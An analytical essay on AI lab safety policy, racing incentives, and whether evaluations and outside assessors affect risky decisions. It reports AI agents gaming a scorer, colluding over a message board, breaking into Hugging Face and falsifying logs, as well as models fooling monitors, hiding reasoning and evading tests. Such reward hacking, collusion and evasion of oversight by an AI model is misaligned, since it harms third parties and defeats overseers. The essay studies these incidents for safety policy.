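Suppose two companies finish similar models at the same time and get the same worrying test result. Each can release its model now or hold it for six months to build safeguards. Suppose also that each company earns 8 from sales if both release or both hold. If only one releases, it earns 13 and the other earns 3. Each release without safeguards also costs each company 3, because an accident with either model would bring strict new laws and public distrust of the whole industry.

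| | Company B holds | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **Company A releases** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, Company A does better by releasing. If B holds, A gets 10 instead of 8, and if B releases, A gets 2 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both release and get 2, although each would get 8 if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pace of AI development might have to slow to give society time to prepare.

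In this example, releasing always brings a company 5 more in sales, so a company will release if it expects its own release to cost it less than 5. If a test result convinced both companies that the cost was 6, not 3, both would hold without any agreement. But the table doesn't include the harm to everyone else, so a result that showed a large danger to the public and a small one to the companies wouldn't change either company's decision.

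An agreement could also solve the problem if each company could check that the other was keeping to it. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company thought the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, did not think Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

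### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had already used competition to justify weakening its own policy. From September 2023, the company had publicly promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until its protections kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and the protections weren't ready. The promise covered the risk from Anthropic's own models, regardless of what other developers did.

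Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the forefront, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

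The argument holds only if Anthropic's presence at the front reduces risk by more than its own models and the extra competition add. Anthropic asserts this in the policy but offers little evidence. One critic objected that a careful company stops being careful if it moves as fast as a reckless one to keep up.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is widest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even the most powerful governments could not steal it or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It also promises to keep its protections against chemical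 and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3.

Anthropic sets out its other safety goals in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company will publicly grade its progress towards them, but they are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress:

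| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
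| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay covers the situation that worried Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

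### A reason not to declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic's other justification was that the old policy gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The required protections would have included security against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years.

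Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky expected the public to gain little from it. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but outsiders can't easily check this.

The invented example above shows why an expensive response creates this pressure. With harm of 100 and safeguards that cost 5, the company should have acted whenever the chance of danger was above 5%. If the only adequate response were a halt that cost 60, that figure would rise to 60%. In principle, the cost should affect what the company does but not how dangerous it thinks the model is. But if a policy requires a halt as soon as a model crosses a threshold, people who think the halt would be a mistake can avoid it only by changing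 the policy or by deciding that the model has not crossed the threshold.

A company can go ahead despite a worrying result without anyone lying. When the evidence is in the "zone of ambiguity", staff can ask for another test, give more weight to the reassuring findings, or interpret a vague word in the threshold narrowly. Each choice may be reasonable by itself.

Removing the automatic halt should make it easier for a company to be honest about the danger, but that honesty then has less effect on what the company does. Anthropic was more open about its doubts in its August 2026 Risk Report than in February's, as Karnofsky would have predicted, although METR's criticism in between may also have contributed. Companies don't always understate the danger to avoid a halt. OpenAI rated Astra Critical despite the halt attached to that level, though only once it considered its safeguards sufficient.

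### The argument over the broken promise

Some critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise that people had relied on, even when choosing careers. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Critics had expected Anthropic to adjust the protections as it learned more, but not to drop the basic idea that a dangerous result would lead to a pause. They also argued that a company has not really committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient.

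Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. He had always regarded the first policy as an early version that would need major changes, and had been pushing for the new one for about a year. He also doubts that a lone pause would help. He expects that if Anthropic stopped while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, it would look alarmist and competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He doesn't rule out a future pause, but thinks it would be unwise to promise one without knowing the political situation or how convincing the evidence would be.

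He also doubts that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the two-company example, a company that saw no downside to an unprotected release would get 8 whether both companies held or both released, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to hold. If many companies think this way, they will need better evidence of danger before they agree to hold.

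Karnofsky was defending Anthropic, his own employer. Critics pointed out that people there stood to gain a great deal from the company's future stock market listing.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three choices once it no longer believed in pausing alone. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later use an exception, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

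Williams and Freund still thought Anthropic had lost something. The promise had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate protections, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. Anthropic would attract much less attention by reporting that the risk was unacceptable and defending the release. Other companies could also use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more in return. Williams and Freund also thought that if the problem needs collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

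Anthropic dropped its promise before any model had required it to either pause or break that promise, so the rewrite doesn't show what the company would have done with a clearly dangerous model. But even the first company to publish a voluntary commitment of this kind dropped it as the hardest part of keeping it approached, which shows that such commitments may not last.

### Marginal risk

The old promise always had exceptions. METR's 2023 proposal for such policies suggested that a developer could continue if it thought its rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other remedy, including lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

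According to GovAI, Anthropic's exception at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its requirements if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, though that minimum is lower when the other developer's safeguards are weaker.

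These clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, filters on a second model will stop few attacks and still block some harmless requests. The argument is sometimes right, but it can mislead when several companies use it, as this invented example shows:

| Unprotected models available | Attacks per year |
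|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One | 50 |
| Two | 52 |

Once the first company has released its model, the second can truthfully say that releasing its own will add only 2 attacks. With both models available, the first company can also say that protecting its model would prevent only 2, although protecting both models would prevent 42.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It is hard to decide which risks are unavoidable. In the example, the two companies could avoid most of the attacks, but only by acting together.

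Anthropic set several conditions for using this argument. If it thinks the industry as a whole is creating high risk, it must say so, compare its abilities and protections with its competitors', and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. These conditions make it harder to use the argument quietly, but the argument still depends on facts about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information about them.

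### Pressure inside a company

Competition also affects how much time testers get. Apollo, for example, had only three days to test Astra. Frequent testing can also leave less time for thorough tests. Anthropic originally required full evaluations at least every three months, but extended the interval to six months in October 2024 after finding that teams ran frequent tests at the expense of more comprehensive ones.

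Companies can also revise a threshold or the protections attached to it as their models get closer. The change log in Anthropic's policy and GovAI's analysis describe three examples:

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would now lead to more testing and preparation, not automatically to stronger protections |
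| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | A model able to replace an entry-level researcher no longer counted as crossing a threshold, and only a doubling of the pace of AI progress did |

Anthropic made the second change eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It made the third in the same month it said that ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the old threshold was becoming harder. If a model reached that threshold, the old rule required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

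Anthropic gave reasons for the first two changes. It had decided that the level of self-copying it first had in mind did not require ASL-3 protections. It also thought that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people help with biological weapons, so protection against a few skilled employees would make little difference. Both reasons are plausible. A company learns more about a danger as its models approach it, so changes at that point could come from better understanding as well as convenience.

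Some of Anthropic's revisions made its policy stricter, as we would expect if the company were only learning. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025. These thresholds applied to abilities that its models did not yet have, so they placed little burden on the company at the time. Most of the changes that had an immediate effect loosened a requirement.

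The February rewrite also removed the policy's references to hacking, which Anthropic had been assessing but never made a formal category. GovAI found no explanation for the removal. The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. The timing may be a coincidence, given how long Karnofsky had worked on the rewrite.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement about risk. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust, so they can propose moving an inconvenient threshold that they would otherwise have to act on. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Leaders can use this authority to be stricter than the advice if they are careful, or to go ahead if they are worried about a competitor.

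### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Advisers also need to feel free to give unwelcome advice. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

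OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave few details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The three researchers dispute this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

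Wang, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they write, she reported it within minutes. They also deny leaking information to a news site about how hard OpenAI's newer models were to monitor.

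Korbak and colleagues say that the rules for working with outside investigators were still being developed during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they acted within the norms of the time. They worry that their former coworkers are now afraid to raise concerns, and that OpenAI could use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that handles valuable and dangerous information needs rules about sharing it, and safety staff can break those rules like anyone else. No public evidence shows that OpenAI dismissed the three to suppress a test result. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything similar. That could include talking to outside evaluators, which is one way an inconvenient result reaches someone with no stake in the release.

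### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had led to the decision.

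Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is evidence against the simple view that competing companies never slow down unless their rivals do. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also just gone public, on 19 November, and had new shareholders to satisfy. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, noted that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, such as moving many researchers from improving models' abilities to safety work.

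Delaying a large training run may have very little effect on when dangerous models arrive. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that a delay at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Its staff can presumably keep finding better methods in smaller experiments and use them when the large run begins. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

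According to the group's model, waiting before using a new model to improve later ones would have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model this way. Lifland estimates that doing so throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggested as a legal requirement, would delay it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they come from forecasters who want to pause AI research as soon as possible.

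The estimate also leaves out part of the delay's purpose, which was to give Anthropic six more weeks to work on security and alignment before training began. If that work makes the model much harder to steal or less likely to deceive people, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later. Anthropic has not yet published evidence of how much the work helped.

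No test result triggered the delay either, so the delay is weak evidence that a company would stop because of one. It does show that Anthropic is sometimes willing to slow down alone, even though it refused in February to promise that it would pause alone. But a company that chooses the timing and length of a delay can choose one that won't hurt its business too much, which it can't do when a test unexpectedly shows that its best model is dangerous. Speaking about earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not only ad hoc decisions.

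OpenAI had also slowed down, pausing some of its training over the summer and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so Anthropic had less reason than usual to fear falling behind. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up only a small part of that lead, but Karnofsky feared a pause might take years, which would use up all of it.

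## Do evaluations come too late to affect the risky decisions?

Evaluators do much of their testing in the weeks before a public release. This makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse a model, but less sense if the model could do harm before customers can use it. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release was inadequate for managing the risks. It recommended testing earlier in development and getting better at forecasting what models will be able to do, rather than running more pre-release tests.

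Companies usually use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. During that time, a thief could have copied the model, or the model could have tampered with Anthropic's code. After a test in the sixth week, Anthropic could still have withheld the model from customers, but it would have been too late to prevent use by staff, which began in February. Anthropic did check the model's behaviour before wide internal use, but set aside only 24 hours to do so.

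Some risks arise even before internal deployment, because a model may already run code and use tools during training, and does so in many capability evaluations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks public release is no longer the important barrier. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes him as saying that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". OpenAI's agents had already caused harm during training or internal evaluations by then.

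### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems it later used to test Astra. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but many found a way to communicate and set up a message board. On 11 July, they began a coordinated attack on Hugging Face. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day.

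OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Some of the problems in ExploitGym were unintentionally impossible, and the trouble usually began when agents received one and started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the answers. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

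The agents organised large projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

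No test before a public release would have come in time to prevent the attack, because the agents were never part of a public product. Outside testing did not prevent it either. METR's *Updates* lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol published on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack. If so, OpenAI's own testers were using models with weaker safeguards than its customers had.

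METR's investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the two first planned, and had about 1,300 very long records to read. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. METR said the redactions had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

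The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. The earlier incidents might show whether OpenAI had enough warning to prevent the attack. METR had called for broader investigations to look for the training runs that reinforced the bad behaviour and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that such investigations could take weeks or months.

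### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening its protections during training and testing. It checked each research job it had stopped before letting it resume. Fortune reports that the two-week halt in reinforcement learning was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In the meantime, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to check their behaviour and its new safeguards. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

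Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on models that staff were using and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It left some other runs in which models used tools unmonitored. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning.

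Monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, which is a lot for a company short of it, but unlike a pause, monitoring lets research continue.

The new system is far from perfect, as the slow shutdown of a misbehaving agent on 20 September showed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

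OpenAI's new blocking alignment evaluations happen early enough to affect the decision about internal deployment. But they would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents broke in during an evaluation. The first test with tools, however early it happens, has to rely on isolation and monitoring because the company doesn't yet know how the model will behave.

In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a similar pause, suggesting that it did not need one. This is hard to reconcile with Axios's report that, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic had found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. By late September, Anthropic had also reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).

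### Agents inside four companies

METR had studied this kind of risk several months before the break-in. In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models.

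METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. The table draws on METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings.

| Question | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful actions could the agents take? | Benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies use agents | They could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
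| Motive: would they attempt such actions? | Known incidents, and the incentives that training creates | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits in order to succeed or appear to. METR knew of no extreme attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Information about the companies' monitoring, and experiments with misleading reasoning | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and were possible to disable or fool |

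METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Some of the evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models did their hardest thinking in written reasoning, which monitors can read, so METR thought these models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This is less reassuring for later models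 such as Astra, which leave more out of their written reasoning.

METR put little weight on tests that use artificial situations to measure how models tend to behave. It relied more on real incidents and included 44 of them in its report, according to the newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The newsletter argues that lawmakers who focus on testing public products before release miss the most significant risks.

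METR published the report on 19 May, about seven weeks before the ExploitGym run. Its finding on motive fits what happened in July quite well, since agents with impossible tasks overstepped their limits to get a passing score. The finding could have given OpenAI a reason to isolate its agents more carefully, but it was too general to show which tasks were broken or where the isolation would fail. An early result also has to reach the people preparing the next test and lead them to change their plans.

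The companies had less control over this report than over some earlier ones. They could redact their private information but had no right to approve the report as a whole. However, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the project without the public knowing. METR also avoided drawing attention to comparisons between the companies and held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. One reader commented that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need the evaluation.

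### Testing a company instead of a model

METR now recommends assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of testing a single model at release. The assessment would cover every model the company uses, including any it never intends to release. It would also cover the company's monitoring and security, which may affect the danger as much as the model does.

METR proposes that outside assessors answer three questions about each developer:

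- Has training made its models behave better, or has it only hidden the evidence of worse problems?
- Could its internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI speeding up the growth of its models' abilities?

Assessors would need to know about the company's internal incidents to answer the question about training. Suppose a company catches its model lying several times and then trains it not to lie. If the company then catches fewer lies, the model may have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection. An assessor who sees only the finished model can't easily tell which.

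METR lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. Companies also gave METR deeper access during that period. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to study the material and share their evidence and conclusions.

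But deeper access doesn't guarantee the public will see more evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question about which METR was very uncertain.

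Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in, argues that outside assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could judge whether the assessors did a good job. Cotra thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so collecting better evidence should come before checking whether companies have kept their promises.

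Regular assessments can also come too late. The first exercise ended on 16 March, and METR published its findings about two months later. If METR repeated the exercise every six months with the same delay, its latest published evidence would always be two to eight months old. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two exercises.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came after a longer delay. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Assessors with permanent access could warn the company much sooner, even if the public had to wait for the full report.

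### Keeping the strongest models internal

A test before release is even less useful if the company never releases the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models.

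According to these sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how often the models behaved this way or how many employees held each view.

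Keeping a model internal does have some advantages. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't access, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. The company could still let the public benefit through narrower products, for example in science or mathematics, as some people suggested to Mills.

But an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because OpenAI had not released the agents that carried it out. An internal model may also have access to source code and research systems that no customer could reach.

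A model that stays internal could also escape outside attention. System cards and much outside testing depend on a launch, so a company that stopped releasing its best models could end up publishing less about the ones that matter most, unless it agreed to other assessments. Internal models can still have large effects on the world, and one could help its developer build more powerful successors. In its 2025 argument for earlier testing, METR also said that very capable models could give AI companies immense power and that the public has a right to know what is going on.

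### The costs of testing earlier

Testing earlier also means letting less familiar models use tools, often without the safeguards that customers face. If each agent in a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident, and a company runs 20,000 agents whose chances are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 86%. If better isolation reduced each agent's chance to 1 in a million, the overall chance would fall to about 2%. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited each other, so a company should also plan for hundreds of agents misbehaving together.

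Good tests are also expensive. To test whether a model can exploit a flaw it has never seen, a company can buy a zero-day vulnerability, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One person told Axios he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. If the company used the flaw to test an early version of a model, it might need a new one for the final version.

An early result may not apply to the finished model either. Further training could add a dangerous ability or correct bad behavior. For example, it largely removed Claude Opus 4's willingness to follow harmful instructions. A company that tests at many points in training will also get more false alarms. It probably makes sense to run cheap automatic tests often and save the expensive ones for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving a model access to the company's own code.

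Even very thorough testing would miss some problems that appear in real use. OpenAI learned how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was only after the public rollout had begun. The message board arose when thousands of agents ran side by side, some of them on impossible tasks, a combination nobody had planned. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed it. METR's judgement that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research also relied partly on months of public use.

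A company can limit the harm from such surprises by giving a model to a small group of staff first, monitoring their use closely, and widening access gradually. It can then turn what goes wrong into new tests, as OpenAI did when it built its decoy test from the break-in. But learning this way works only if the company notices the early failures and they are small enough to recover from.

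## Can governments and outside evaluators make results count?

Deeper access helps outside evaluators find problems earlier, but a company can read their findings and carry on as before. The findings will change its plans only if someone with power over the decision is persuaded by them, or if a law requires the company to respond.

Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would build agreement about the dangers of AI. In February 2026 it reported seeing only "some of this effect", partly because it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Political attention had also shifted to competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic still thought that governments could act effectively, but it no longer expected them to do so naturally as models became more capable.

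### Why people read the same result differently

Most evaluations are black-box tests, in which testers give a model inputs and study its outputs without examining how it produces them. Two deliberately unrealistic models show that such a test proves little by itself.

The first model is a look-up table that contains a perfect answer to every question in a test of biological weapons knowledge, and nothing else. It would get full marks but could not help anyone with a question outside the test. The second model recognises every question in the test and passes it to a component that gives a harmless answer. It answers any other question using its full, dangerous ability. It would look safe however often testers ran the test.

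Nobody thinks current models work in either of these ways, though contamination and evaluation awareness are milder versions of the same problems. But people dismiss the two examples because of their beliefs about how models learn, and those beliefs can't come from the test scores. Two people who start with different beliefs can therefore draw different conclusions from the same result, even if both reason well.

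Suppose two officials are considering a model that might be safe, openly dangerous, or dangerous but able to hide it in tests. The test catches every openly dangerous model, and this model passes.

| Possibility | Official A, before | Official A, after | Official B, before | Official B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 98.8% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Openly dangerous | 19% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Dangerous but hides it | 1% | 1.2% | 30% | 37.5% |

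Official A now has little reason to worry, while Official B still puts the chance of danger above one in three. Running the test again would not reduce their disagreement, because a model that hides its abilities would pass every time. They would need another kind of evidence, such as results from examining the model's internal workings.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a political version of this disagreement that he calls the "rabbit-duck problem". When evaluators report that a model schemed under certain conditions, people who already feared scheming notice that it schemed, while sceptics notice the conditions. Leicht thinks this would make it very hard to agree on a level of scheming that should keep a model off the internet. Safety advocates would say the model had reached that level, and opponents of regulation would call the evidence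 a toy example.

He also worried about what happens when alarming results never affect a release. When OpenAI's o1 was a leading model, he saw everyone getting used to inaction. If the results showed serious danger, evaluators should have been demanding that companies stop. If they only hinted at danger from later models, the dramatic reporting was misleading. Either way, the evaluators would lose credibility, and if o1 did no obvious harm, sceptics could cite that to dismiss the next warning.

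Because frightening results also advertise a model's abilities, Leicht feared that people would come to see evaluations as part of the companies' publicity.

### What moved American officials in 2026

Officials took alarming results about hacking seriously. The Trump administration quickly changed its position on AI risk after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a White House that had spent months dismissing such risks and trying to override state safety laws. By June, the White House had ordered a testing programme, and senior officials had discussed requiring licences for leading models, much as drugs need approval. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote that the model's hacking abilities had motivated her to support a bipartisan federal bill.

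A capability result seems to have been the main cause of this change. It was unusually persuasive because the model had found flaws in software that governments use, and the makers of that software could confirm them. Anthropic had also given up sales by withholding the model, which made the warning harder to dismiss as advertising. The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain the change, because it came later, in July.

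Some people close to the administration still partly dismissed the warning. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, but he accepted that there was "some truth" in it (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

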